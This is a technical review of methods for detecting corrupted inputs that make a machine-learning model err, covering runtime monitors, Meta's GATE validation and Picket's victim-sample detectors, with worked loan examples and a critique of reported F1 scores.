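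Guérin and colleagues consider a definition without this ambiguity, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. But that definition depends on the model, and it applies to a set of images, so it can't be used to tell whether a single query is OOD.

The second objection is that a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones, which would be true even if everyone agreed on the boundary between the two. Suppose the network receives 1,000 original images and a brightened copy of each, and a perfect OOD detector flags every copy and no original. The following results are calculated from the measured accuracies for brightness, and recall and precision refer to wrong predictions.

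| Brightness factor of the copies | Wrong predictions flagged | Right predictions flagged | Wrong predictions missed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 196 | 804 | 63 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 448 | 552 | 63 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 621 | 379 | 63 | 91% | 62% |

The detector makes no mistakes at its own task, yet at factor 2 four out of five alarms are false.

Guérin and colleagues ran the same test on a larger scale. They took three image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained objects from classes the network didn't know (novelty), three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained deliberate attacks. They tested the 27 pairings on two network architectures, for a total of 54 scenarios. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels for familiar and OOD images.

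For images from new classes, the check's precision was 1 by definition, because the network can't output their correct class. But its median recall was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these scenarios. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks, and precision fell well below 1 because the network classified many of these images correctly.

For a check on corrupted inputs, the false alarms matter more than the missed errors. A perfect OOD detector flags every image in the OOD set, so the only errors it misses are natural errors, which occur on ordinary test images. A lender that wants to find only victim samples doesn't need to catch those. But the false alarms are mostly tolerated corruptions, which the lender wants to let through.

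The simulation also favours OOD detection by assuming that the detector recognises every altered image. In a loan table, a corrupted record can look just like another person's clean one, so OOD detection can miss victim samples too.

The monitor that best detects OOD images may not be the one that best detects the network's errors. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, the two targets gave different rankings. A monitor called Outside-the-Box records the range of internal activity that the training images produce and rejects anything outside it. It clearly had the highest recall for the network's errors, but not for OOD images. For the monitors that needed a threshold, the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1. This requires labels, so those monitors would probably do worse in use.

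They also tested a small change that uses knowledge of the model, removing the training images it misclassified before fitting the monitor. ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that learns from all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of safe input. With misclassified images removed, the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68. The gain is small but consistent across scenarios, and the change takes almost no extra work.

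### Two monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues compare a monitor that checks only the input with one that uses the model's internal values. Both monitor a small version of the YOLOv5 object detector, which locates the runway in images taken during landing. The input-only monitor, called OOD, measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training data. The other monitor, called OMS, works like Outside-the-Box. It records the values in the network's last layer for correct detections in the training images, encloses them in boxes, and rejects an image whose values fall outside the boxes.

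The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. The researchers added five kinds of corruption to these images, at three levels each. They reported the shares of all images that a monitor rightly rejected, wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted. The table converts some of their figures into the share of images that each monitor rejected and the share of those rejected images that the model got wrong.

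| Images | Model wrong | OOD monitor rejects | Model wrong on those | OMS monitor rejects | Model wrong on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 19% | 21% | 11% | 38% |
| Fog, light | 24% | 40% | 22% | 13% | 40% |
| Brightness, medium | 45% | 98% | 45% | 22% | 59% |
| Defocus blur, heavy | 62% | 100% | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| Gaussian noise, light | 32% | 100% | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60% | 100% | 60% | 18% | 20% |

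On uncorrupted images, the OOD monitor was little better at finding errors than picking images at random. The model was wrong on 21% of the images the monitor rejected and on 20% of all images. The OMS monitor caught almost the same number of errors with fewer than half as many false alarms (6.6% of all images against 15.0%).

The same pattern holds within each corruption. Under light noise, the OOD monitor rejected nearly every image, including the 68% on which the model was right. It detected the noise but could not separate the noisy images the model got right from those it got wrong. The OMS monitor did separate them under light fog and medium brightness, where the model was wrong much more often on the rejected images than on the rest.

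But using the model's internal values didn't always help. Under medium noise, the model was wrong on 60% of all images but on only 20% of those that the OMS monitor rejected, so rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught more errors. Dario and colleagues explain that the OMS monitor depends on the network's internal values, so a corruption that disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too. They therefore recommend using the OOD monitor first, to remove clearly damaged images, and then the OMS monitor on the rest. They accept the high rejection rate under corruption because corrupted images should be rare in practice.

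Combining monitors caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. With a third monitor that checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the planned operating conditions, the system rejected about half of the model's errors on uncorrupted images, but it also wrongly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use. The experiment covers one network and one simple monitor of each type, and its standard for errors is strict: a prediction counts as wrong unless the predicted box and the true one overlap by at least 70%. A better OOD monitor might produce fewer false alarms on uncorrupted images, but it would still have to reject noisy images that the model gets right, because they are unlike the training data.

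### Tolerance in Meta's pipelines

Work on Meta's tabular data suggests that this problem isn't limited to images. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that checks each day's data before Meta retrains its models on it. The system checks batches rather than single queries, but a similar question arises. Under the paper's definition, a day's data is corrupted only if a model retrained on it performs worse, so a broken feature that the model hardly uses doesn't count.

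Shankar and colleagues state that this tolerance differs for each pipeline, meaning the programs that prepare data for a model, train the model and run it. They base this on experience and don't publish measurements of tolerance. Their account of an earlier alerting tool gives some support. The tool alerted an engineer whenever the share of filled-in values in a feature fell by more than 30%, and it raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. They spent months adjusting the threshold, and the best setting varied significantly between datasets. Differences in the models' tolerance would explain this, but so would columns that naturally fluctuate more in some datasets than in others.

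Meta already had schema checks, but they didn't solve the problem. Shankar and colleagues call schema validation necessary but not sufficient, since most pipelines have some form of it and still have corrupted data. They rejected weighting each alert by the feature's importance to the model because some models, such as deep networks, have no clearly defined importance scores, and because the scores change whenever a model is retrained.

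The GATE method groups correlated features and summarises each group with six statistics, including the share of filled-in values and the mean. It then measures how far the day's summary is from those of the most similar earlier days. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), a second paper on the system, treats the model as a black box. However, GATE does use one kind of information about the model, because its comparison excludes any earlier day that led to a drop in performance.

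Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on a month of data from each of two Instagram pipelines with at least 20,000 features. When they set each method's threshold to catch 90% of failures, GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier nearest-neighbour method on one pipeline and 1.3 times on the other. The first pipeline failed on only about five to ten days of the month (17% to 33%, depending on the definition of failure), so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a check can get much better at predicting harm to a model without examining the model, if its designers know which past faults did harm.

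### The case for model-agnostic checks

A lender might use the same application form in two models, one to predict default and one to detect fraud. One rule on the income field covers both models and still works when the lender replaces either of them. A check tailored to a model must be prepared separately for each one, and perhaps again after every update. This is a lot of work at Meta, where many models retrain several times a week. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* also starts with general rules and leaves tests for specific classes of model to future work.

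Simple rules have a further advantage in regulated industries. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify a monitor made of explicit rules, and that an input-only monitor can reject an image before the model runs.

Model-agnostic checks can also lead engineers to the source of a fault. Shankar and colleagues describe a model with more than 10,000 features whose drop in performance went unexplained for several days. Most features had at least one abnormal statistic, so checking them one by one didn't help. Many features in GATE's most abnormal group had names related to audio, which pointed the engineers to a sound-related bug.

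A fault can be worth repairing even if it doesn't change the current model's prediction. The extra zero in the income field does no harm under model A, but it will change decisions if the lender switches to model B. It can also harm later models through training. Shankar and colleagues describe how queries with broken features become training data for the next version of a model, which then performs badly once engineers have repaired the features. With model A, the lender can approve the $150,000 loan without delay and still ask the clerk to correct the income before the record enters the training data.

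## How can a detector learn which corrupted inputs a given model will get wrong?

A detector can't recover the clean version x* from a live query x, but its designers can take a clean record whose right answer they know, corrupt it, and see whether the model's prediction changes. Repeating this thousands of times gives them a set of corruptions labelled harmful or harmless for that model, which they can use to train a classifier to tell the two apart.

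Picket (Liu and colleagues, posted June 2020, revised July 2021) applies this idea to tables. A neural network called PicketNet measures how well each value in a record fits the other values. Small classifiers called victim-sample detectors use these measurements to estimate whether corruption has caused a wrong prediction.

### Predicting each field from the others

PicketNet learns by hiding one feature of a training record at a time and predicting it from the rest. This needs no human labels, because the hidden value is the right answer. The network first turns every field into a vector. It keeps numbers as they are, learns a vector for each category, and combines word vectors for short texts.

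The vectors then pass through six layers of self-attention, an operation that replaces each field's vector with a weighted average over all the fields:

output for field i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d)

The network computes the vectors q, k and v with learned weights. Field j counts for more in the average if kⱼ matches qᵢ closely. The softmax function makes the weights wᵢⱼ positive and sum to 1. Here d is the length of the vectors.

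Each layer computes two such averages for every field and adds them. In the value stream, q and k come from the values in the record, so the weights can differ between records. For example, tax might be a good guide to income for an employee but a poor one for a self-employed applicant with large deductions. In the schema stream, q and k come from a learned vector for each column. These vectors are the same for every record, so this stream captures relations between columns that hold throughout the table, such as the one between income and tax.

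The reconstruction loss measures how far the prediction misses the hidden value. For a number, it is the squared error:

ℓᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

For a category or a text, PicketNet has to pick out the true value from a small set that also contains randomly chosen alternatives, Zᵢ. Liu and colleagues use four alternatives. The loss is the cross-entropy:

ℓᵢ = −log( exp(sim(xᵢ, Oᵢ)) / Σᵣ exp(sim(r, Oᵢ)) )

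Here Oᵢ is the network's output vector for the hidden field, r runs over five candidates (the true value and four alternatives), and sim is the cosine similarity between a candidate's vector and Oᵢ. If all five candidates are equally similar to the output, the loss is log 5, or 1.61. Because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, the loss lies between 0.43 and 3.42, while the squared error for a mistyped number has no upper limit.

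The training table may contain corrupted rows, so Picket filters it early in training. Picket trains PicketNet on all rows for 50 passes and records each row's losses over the next 20. It divides each loss by the median loss for that feature and adds up the results for each row. Rows with random or systematic damage have high totals because their values don't fit together. Rows that an attacker has planted to distort training tend to have unusually low totals, because the attacker concentrates them in a few places and the network learns them quickly. Picket drops the rows at both extremes and continues training PicketNet on the remaining rows, C. The operator also trains the downstream model f on C.

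### Making victim samples on purpose

Picket next runs f on every row of C and keeps the rows that f gets right. It picks one of these at random, adds artificial noise to make a damaged copy x, and runs f on x. The copy is noisy but right if f(x) still equals the known answer y, and a victim sample otherwise.

For example, an applicant earned $60,000, paid $15,000 in tax, borrowed $150,000 and repaid it. The lender's usual model approves loans up to four times income and ignores tax. If a corrupted copy of the record changes the income to $45,000, the limit is $180,000 and the model still approves the loan, so the copy is noisy but right. If the income is changed to $30,000, the limit falls to $120,000 and the model wrongly rejects the loan, so the copy is a victim sample. Changing the tax has no effect on this model. A model that relied on tax would produce different labels for the same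 corrupted copies.

Picket repeats the process for each class until the clean rows, the noisy rows that the model still gets right and the victim samples are in the ratio 1:1:2. If every damaged row were a victim sample, a classifier could get a perfect score just by detecting damage. Including noisy rows that the model gets right prevents this, because a rule that flags all damage is then wrong on a third of its flags.

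Making enough victim samples can take many attempts. If f gets 10,000 rows of a class right and noise flips one prediction in ten, Picket must run f about 200,000 times to collect 20,000 victim samples, and it uses only 10,000 of the 180,000 harmless copies it makes. This takes little compute if f is a small model on the designer's own computer, but it could be expensive if f belongs to a company that charges for each prediction.

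A weakness of the procedure is that it starts from rows used to train f. Flexible models often fit their training data better than new data. The image network that Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified 0.25% of its training images but 6.3% of the ordinary test images. If training rows also lie further from the decision boundary than new queries do, f will withstand more noise on them, and the labels will overstate how much noise it tolerates on new queries. Designers can avoid this by making the victim samples from labelled rows held out of f's training.

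### Which noise to inject

Liu and colleagues rescale numeric columns to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the sizes in the table are in standard deviations of the column.

| Noise in the detectors' training data | Share of a row's fields affected | Size for numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Random, strong | 40% | normal, σ = 4 |
| Random, medium | 25% | normal, σ = 2 |
| Random, weaker | 15% | normal, σ = 1.5 |
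| Random, slight but everywhere | 100% | normal, σ = 0.25 |
| Gradient-based (FGSM) | follows the gradient | at most 0.1 per feature |

In categorical and text fields, the random noise replaces the value with another from the same column. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) simulates an attacker who knows the model:

x = x* + ε·sign(∇L)

L measures how wrong the model's output is, and its gradient ∇L gives the direction to change each feature to increase L. FGSM moves every feature by the same small amount ε in that direction. In a linear model, this moves the score towards the boundary by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With the weights of 2 and 0.1 from the earlier two-feature example and ε = 0.1, the score shifts by 0.21, which flips the prediction only for rows that were already close to the boundary. The strong random noise produces victim samples that can lie far beyond the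 boundary.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the real noise in advance, so they mix several kinds to teach the detectors an approximate boundary between good queries and victim samples. This mixture may not closely resemble real damage. Schelter and colleagues report from their experience with *JENGA* that it is difficult to generate synthetic corruption that represents what happens in practice. The clerk in the loan example usually gets one field wrong, but the strong random noise damages about four fields on a ten-field form. The mixture also contains no unit errors, such as an income ten times too large.

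Designers can change the noise without changing anything else, because the labels come from running f on the corrupted inputs. They could use the unit and typing errors that Chandler and colleagues simulate in CURED, or replay corrections from the lender's own records.

### One detector for each prediction

The detectors are logistic regressions, one for each class. With T features in the table, a detector receives 2T inputs, namely the raw features x₁ to x_T and the reconstruction losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_T. It estimates the probability that the query is a victim sample as

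p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = a + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢℓᵢ

where a, b and c are numbers learned from the labelled examples. Because the losses remain separate, the detector can give more weight to a badly fitting value in a feature on which f relies than to one in a feature that hardly affects f. In this way the coefficients c absorb some of the model's noise tolerance.

PicketNet computes the losses from x, so they add no information to the raw features, but they present it in a form that a logistic regression can use. A logistic regression only adds up weighted inputs, so it can't detect from the raw features that an income of 5 doesn't go with a tax payment of 15 when both values are common. PicketNet has already learned that relation, and its losses express the mismatch as a single number.

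Having a separate detector for each class makes it possible to use the direction of an error. The squared error is the same whether an income is 55 too low or 55 too high, but for this lender an income that is too low can only turn an approval into a refusal, and one that is too high can only do the opposite. A detector that handles only refusals can therefore treat a low, badly fitting income as a warning, and a detector for approvals can do the same with a high one.

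The paper is inconsistent about which examples belong to which detector. Its text groups the training examples by their original class y, but chooses the detector for a live query by the prediction f(x), and y and f(x) differ for every victim sample. If the examples were grouped by y, the "approve" detector would train on clean and damaged rows that f approves, together with victim samples that f refuses. It could separate them perfectly by copying f and flagging whatever f refuses. But a live query reaches this detector only if f approves it, so the detector would never raise an alarm.

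If f is linear, a logistic regression on the raw features could learn that copy almost exactly. Liu and colleagues report useful detection with linear models, so their experiments probably grouped the examples by f(x). Anyone who rebuilds Picket should do the same. With this grouping, the "refuse" detector learns to tell correct refusals from refusals that should have been approvals.

### Following one query

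The numbers in the next example are invented. The application has three features, all in thousands of dollars: income (mean 50, standard deviation 25), income tax (mean 12.5, standard deviation 6.25) and loan (mean 130, standard deviation 80). The clerk typed an income of 5 instead of 60, but entered the tax of 15 and the loan of 150 correctly. In standard deviations from the mean, the query is (−1.8, 0.4, 0.25).

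1. Picket runs f on the query. Four times the recorded income is 20, which is less than 150, so the prediction is "refuse".
2. PicketNet hides the income and predicts 0.4 from the tax and the loan, which corresponds to $60,000. The loss is (−1.8 − 0.4)² = 4.84. It then hides the tax and predicts −1.4, a loss of 3.24, and finally hides the loan and predicts −0.15, a loss of 0.16.
3. Because f(x) is "refuse", Picket passes the three features and three losses to the "refuse" detector. Suppose that this detector has learned z = −2 + 1.5 × tax − 1.5 × loan + 0.8 × income loss + 0.1 × tax loss, with zero weight on the other two inputs.
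4. The result is z = 2.42, so p = 0.92. This is above the threshold of 0.5, and Picket flags the query. Below the threshold, it would have released the refusal.

Two other applications with the same recorded income show how the detector differs from a check on damage alone.

| | Slip, $150,000 loan | Slip, $300,000 loan | True income of $5,000, $150,000 loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, tax, loan | −1.8, 0.4, 0.25 | −1.8, 0.4, 2.125 | −1.8, −1.8, 0.25 |
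| PicketNet's predictions | 0.4, −1.4, −0.15 | 0.4, −1.4, −0.15 | −1.7, −1.4, −1.2 |
| Losses | 4.84, 3.24, 0.16 | 4.84, 3.24, 5.18 | 0.01, 0.16, 2.10 |
| Sum of losses | 8.24 | 13.26 | 2.27 |
| f(x) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| p | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Picket's action | flag | release | release |

The model would have refused the $300,000 loan even with the correct income, since four times $60,000 is only $240,000. A check that ranked queries by damage would still put this application first, because its sum of losses is the highest. The detector releases it because of the negative weight on loan size. The detector also gives a positive weight to tax, which f ignores. A high tax payment is evidence that the applicant's true income was high enough for an approval.

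Computing the losses takes nearly all of the extra time, because PicketNet has to predict every feature. Liu and colleagues measured 0.03 to 0.43 seconds per batch of 100 queries for the losses, and about 0.001 seconds or less for the detectors.

### What Picket needs from the model

Picket labels its detectors' training data by running f, which determines which rows can serve as starting points and which damaged copies count as victim samples. It also uses f(x) to choose which detector checks a live query. PicketNet and its losses don't depend on f, so a lender who replaces the model but keeps the same kind of data can keep PicketNet and only has to make new labels and fit new logistic regressions. This avoids repeating the slow part of training, since PicketNet took Liu and colleagues between about three minutes and 2.3 hours to train on the six main datasets.

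Picket needs only the model's predictions to create the labels, so f can be a black box unless the corrupted inputs come from FGSM, which needs the model's gradient. The models in the experiments (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network) all provide a usable gradient. FGSM doesn't work on a decision tree because the tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient there is zero.

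A designer working with boosted trees could leave out the gradient-based noise, or could compute it on a neural network trained for the same task and still use the trees' predictions to get the labels. The altered loan records described earlier suggest that the second option can work, since those made to fool the neural network RLN usually fooled XGBoost too.

The general recipe is to corrupt clean inputs, query the model, label whether each prediction changed, and train a classifier on those labels. This can be seen as estimating the ideal risk, P(f(x*) ≠ f(x) | x), without writing down any probabilities. In the earlier income example, if designers added a zero to one simulated form in a hundred, they would label about 40% of the records showing $400,000 "changed" for the stricter model B and none for model A. With enough examples, a sufficiently flexible classifier would learn those two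 risks.

Picket departs from this ideal in several ways. The noise it trains on is a guess at the real corruption, and a logistic regression can't represent every pattern of risk. Half of its training examples are victim samples, which are much rarer among live queries, so p is a suspicion score rather than a true probability. The training data also exclude every clean row that f gets wrong, so the detectors don't learn how to treat natural errors.

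### Related detectors with other targets

Some methods apply to whole datasets. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models* (Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much a trained model's performance has changed on new, unlabelled data. The lender could use such an estimate to tell that this week's decisions are less reliable than usual, but not to identify the application with the wrong income.

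A detector can also try to flag every wrong prediction, whatever the cause. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) presents the Risk Advisor, a second model that estimates the risk of failure for any trained classifier without access to its internals. It also divides the uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from randomness in the data, and an epistemic part, which comes from what the classifier hasn't learned. For the lender, the Risk Advisor would cover natural errors, which Picket leaves out. But the clerk couldn't tell from a high risk estimate whether retyping the form could help.

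Other methods don't use artificial corruption. DeepInfer, the system in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024), derives a condition on each feature from the trained network. It marks a prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain based on which conditions the query violates. *RAT* (2025) uses an estimate of the robustness radius at the query as a confidence score, and needs no additional training data. Both methods avoid guessing about future noise, but they can't learn from examples of the errors that clerks or sensors actually make.

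The recipe of corrupting, querying, labelling and training returns on a much larger scale in work on images. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, started from 10,000 photographs and made 250 damaged versions of each. They used ten kinds of degradation at five strengths, and applied them evenly or more strongly to either the main objects or the background. They ran 75 vision models on these images across three tasks and gave each image two scores. For classification, the consistency score is

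C(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ·1[fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x*)]

where αᵢ is the weight of model i, the weights add up to 1, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The accuracy score compares fᵢ(x) with the true label y instead. Wang and colleagues then trained a network to predict the scores from a damaged image, so that it can judge new images without the originals.

A consistency score computed from one model shows whether that model's prediction changed, which is the information an online check needs. Averaging over many models removes that information. If 40 of 50 equally weighted classifiers keep their predictions, the image scores 0.8 whether the deployed model is among the 40 or the other 10. Wang and colleagues average because they want scores that apply across architectures, and they criticise earlier methods for being tied to one. Averaging is sensible for a camera whose images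 go to many models, or to one not yet chosen. An operator with one fixed model could use the same procedure with only that model's responses.

The results also suggest that some harmful damage is hard to recognise. Quality measures designed for human viewers predicted the models' performance poorly. Even networks trained to predict that performance had difficulty with subtle distortions and damage to the background. They also had difficulty predicting the accuracy score, which depends partly on the models' errors on undamaged images.

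*ML-CLIPSim* (2026) likewise measures image quality by the effect on models. It rates one distorted version of a photograph above another if the first changes downstream predictions less. One intended use is training image-compression programs, which, unlike an online check, have the original photograph for comparison.

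## How well do learned detectors work, and how much does knowing the model add?

Liu and colleagues tested Picket mainly on five tables, each with a question that has two possible answers.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 4,898 | 11 numeric | Is the wine of above-average quality? |
| Adult | 32,561 | 5 numeric, 9 categorical | Does this person earn over $50,000 a year? |
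| Marketing | 8,993 | 13 categorical | Is the household's income below $25,000? |
| Restaurant | 12,007 | 3 categorical, 7 text | Is the restaurant in Yelp's cheapest price band? |
| Titanic | 891 | 2 numeric, 5 categorical, 3 text | Did this passenger survive? |

The experiments used 80% of each table for training and the rest for testing. The downstream models were a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network with two hidden layers. Each experiment ran five times with different random splits and noise, and the scores are averages over those runs.

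Low noise damages 20% of the fields in a corrupted row, medium noise 30% and high noise 50%. For numbers, the noise is 1, 3 or 5 standard deviations of the column. Systematic noise, unlike random noise, always adds the same amount to a number. In a categorical or text column, it replaces a value with a fixed wrong one, which also depends on the value in a second column.

Half of each test set consists of victim samples. The other half consists of queries that the model gets right, some clean and some damaged. Liu and colleagues compared eight methods on this task. Four of them train a separate classifier for each predicted class on the same victim samples, and differ only in what the classifiers receive:

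- the raw-feature method uses the values in the query;
- RVAE uses the estimated probability that each field is an outlier, from a robust version of an autoencoder;
- RVAE+ uses both of these;
- Picket uses the values in the query and PicketNet's reconstruction losses.

The other four work differently:

- the confidence method flags queries on which the model's calibrated confidence is low;
- the nearest-neighbour method flags a query if many of the ten most similar records get a different prediction;
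- The Odds Are Odd, which comes from research on image attacks, adds random noise to the query and measures how the model's scores react;
- the outlier-class method gives the model an extra class for corrupted inputs.

All eight detectors used the same artificially corrupted examples, either for training or to choose a threshold. The table gives their F1 scores under low random noise, with logistic regression as the downstream model. RVAE can't handle text, so two columns have gaps.

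| Method | Wine | Adult | Marketing | Restaurant | Titanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picket | 0.782 | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| Raw features | 0.741 | 0.839 | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.828 |
| RVAE+ | 0.752 | 0.849 | 0.857 | – | – |
| RVAE | 0.691 | 0.656 | 0.634 | – | – |
| Outlier class | 0.808 | 0.790 | 0.823 | 0.765 | 0.792 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.663 | 0.783 | 0.791 | 0.670 | 0.649 |
| Confidence | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.777 | 0.759 | 0.706 |
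| The Odds Are Odd | 0.497 | 0.197 | 0.663 | 0.644 | 0.438 |

Medium random noise on Adult gives almost the same picture: 0.8602 for Picket, 0.8352 for raw features and 0.6692 for confidence.

### Two reference scores

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a useless check would get. If half the queries are victim samples, F1 depends on the recall R and the false-alarm rate A as follows:

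F1 = 2R/(1 + R + A)

A check that flags every query has R = A = 1 and an F1 of 0.667. A check that flags half of the queries at random has an F1 of 0.5. So if a method's suspicion score contains no information, its best F1 comes from the threshold that flags everything.

The confidence method almost certainly did that on Wine, where it scored exactly 0.6667 with both linear models under low random, low systematic and high systematic noise. Six averages of five runs are very unlikely to all equal that number by chance. Its score of 0.6692 on Adult suggests it did the same there. Other scores near 0.667 are ambiguous, because a check that catches two thirds of the victims and raises false alarms on one third of the good queries also scores 0.667, even though it partly separates the two groups. Recall and false-alarm rates would distinguish these cases, but the tables contain only F1.

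The next table gives score counts for the three weakest general methods under low and high noise. Each method has 60 scores, from five datasets, three models, two kinds of noise and two noise levels.

| Method | More than 0.01 below 0.667 | Within 0.01 of 0.667 | More than 0.01 above 0.667 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 11 | 23 | 26 |
| Nearest neighbours | 21 | 15 | 24 |
| The Odds Are Odd | 43 | 16 | 1 |

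In 129 of 180 cases, the method beat flagging everything by at most 0.01, if at all. Picket's wide margin over these methods is therefore weak evidence that it works well. Liu and colleagues say The Odds Are Odd failed because random noise reveals less about simple models on tables than about complex networks on images.

A check that scores well below 0.667 misses many victims, though it may still carry some information. The outlier-class method, for instance, scored 0.330 on Wine with the neural network under high random noise. By the formula, that score implies a recall of roughly 20% to 40%, whatever the false-alarm rate.

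A second reference score comes from a perfect damage detector, which flags every corrupted query and no clean one. The first version of the paper, from June 2020, describes the test set as having the same make-up as the detectors' training set, in which half of the good queries are damaged. A perfect damage detector would then have R = 1 and A = 0.5, and would score 0.80. Picket scored more than that in 43 of the 60 cases with low or high noise, so it must usually be separating harmful damage from tolerated damage to some extent. The raw-feature method also passed 0.80 in 28 cases, although it has no separate measure of damage at all. (A check that ignores the model could in principle pass 0.80 too, by flagging only severe damage, which is more likely to change a prediction.)

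### Picket's wins and defeats

Picket had the highest F1 of the eight methods in 49 of the 60 cases. Ten of the other eleven were on Wine. Under medium systematic noise on Wine, it scored 0.7046, compared with 0.7937 for the outlier-class method. With the neural network, its F1 was even lower, at 0.606 under low systematic noise and 0.597 under high, both worse than flagging every query.

The outlier-class method isn't a safe replacement for Picket, even on Wine. With the neural network, its score fell from 0.720 under low random noise to 0.330 under high random noise, where Picket scored 0.780.

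The most informative comparison is between Picket and the raw-feature method. Both learn from the same victim samples and have a separate detector for each prediction, so the gap between them measures what PicketNet's reconstruction losses add. Picket did better in 56 of the 60 cases, but the average gain in F1 was only 0.024.

| Dataset | Average gain in F1 from the losses |
|---|---|
| Restaurant | 0.056 |
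| Adult | 0.024 |
| Wine | 0.016 |
| Marketing | 0.014 |
| Titanic | 0.011 |

When recall and false-alarm rate add up to 1, F1 equals recall. A gain of 0.024 then means catching about two more of every hundred victims and raising about two fewer false alarms per hundred good queries. The larger gain on Restaurant may come from its seven text columns, where a logistic regression on the raw values is unlikely to detect that two descriptions don't go together.

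The choice of damage measure also matters. On the three datasets without text, RVAE's outlier probabilities raised the average F1 of the raw-feature method by about 0.003, while PicketNet's losses raised it by 0.018, so PicketNet adds something that RVAE misses. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, because the tables for low and high noise give no measure of spread and the Titanic test set comes from fewer than 180 passengers.

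Small deliberate changes are harder to detect from the losses. In the June 2020 version, Liu and colleagues attacked the models with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in effect repeats FGSM in small steps. The attack could change each feature by at most 0.2 standard deviations. They used Wine and a sixth dataset, HTRU2, which describes 17,898 possible pulsars with eight numbers each.

| Dataset and model | Picket | Raw features | Confidence |
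|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU2, logistic regression | 0.929 | 0.925 | 0.888 |
| HTRU2, linear SVM | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.853 |
| HTRU2, neural network | 0.954 | 0.944 | 0.742 |
| Wine, logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.827 |

The raw-feature method nearly matches Picket on HTRU2 and narrowly beats it on Wine. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations makes hardly any value look out of place, so the losses carry little information. The confidence method does much better here than under the larger noise, as expected when a small change leaves the altered input close to the decision boundary.

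### When the designers know the noise

The June 2020 version of the paper gives some idea of how much it helps to know the real noise instead of training on a mixture. Its detectors trained on random noise with the same settings as the test's random noise, which damaged 25% of the fields with a standard deviation of 5. The table compares those results with later ones from detectors trained on the mixture. All the results use logistic regression as the downstream model.

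| Dataset | Known noise | Mixture, low test noise | Mixture, high test noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.831 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Adult | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.827 |
| Marketing | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.824 |
| Restaurant | 0.827 | 0.833 | 0.814 |
| Titanic | 0.859 | 0.845 | 0.823 |

The comparison is rough because the test noise differs between columns, but on every dataset except Wine, the score with known noise is within 0.015 of the score with the mixture under low noise. This suggests that knowing the exact noise doesn't help much. The high test noise is stronger than any noise in the mixture, yet scores fall by only a few hundredths on most of the tables.

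Wine is again the exception, and the best method there seems to depend on the training noise. Both versions of the paper include a test in which systematic noise adds one standard deviation to some fields.

| Wine, shift of one standard deviation | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020, trained on strong random noise: Picket | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| June 2020, trained on strong random noise: outlier class | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
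| Revised, trained on the mixture: Picket | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Revised, trained on the mixture: outlier class | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The better method changes for all three models. The test noise is nearly the same, with 25% of the fields shifted in the first version and 20% in the revision. Other details may also have changed between versions, so the mixture may not be the cause. An operator choosing between the two methods should compare them on their own data, with more than one kind of training noise.

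### What the ablation compares

To find out what Picket's separate detectors for each class contribute, Liu and colleagues replaced them with two simpler designs. The unified detector uses one logistic regression for all predicted classes, with the same features and losses as input. The loss-only detector adds up the reconstruction losses and flags queries with a high total. On Adult, the separate detectors scored 0.8489, the unified detector 0.6710 and the loss-only detector 0.7197.

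Liu and colleagues conclude that the loss-only detector does badly because it measures how noisy a query is but not how the noise relates to the model's prediction. That may well be right, but this experiment doesn't establish it, because the loss-only detector lacks several things at once.

| Detector | Raw features | Losses | Victim samples it learns from | Separate detector per prediction | F1 on Adult |
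|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picket | yes | one per feature | the protected model's | yes | 0.8489 |
| Unified | yes | one per feature | the protected model's | no | 0.6710 |
| Loss-only | no | one total | none | no | 0.7197 |
| Missing control | yes | one per feature | another model's | yes | not tested |

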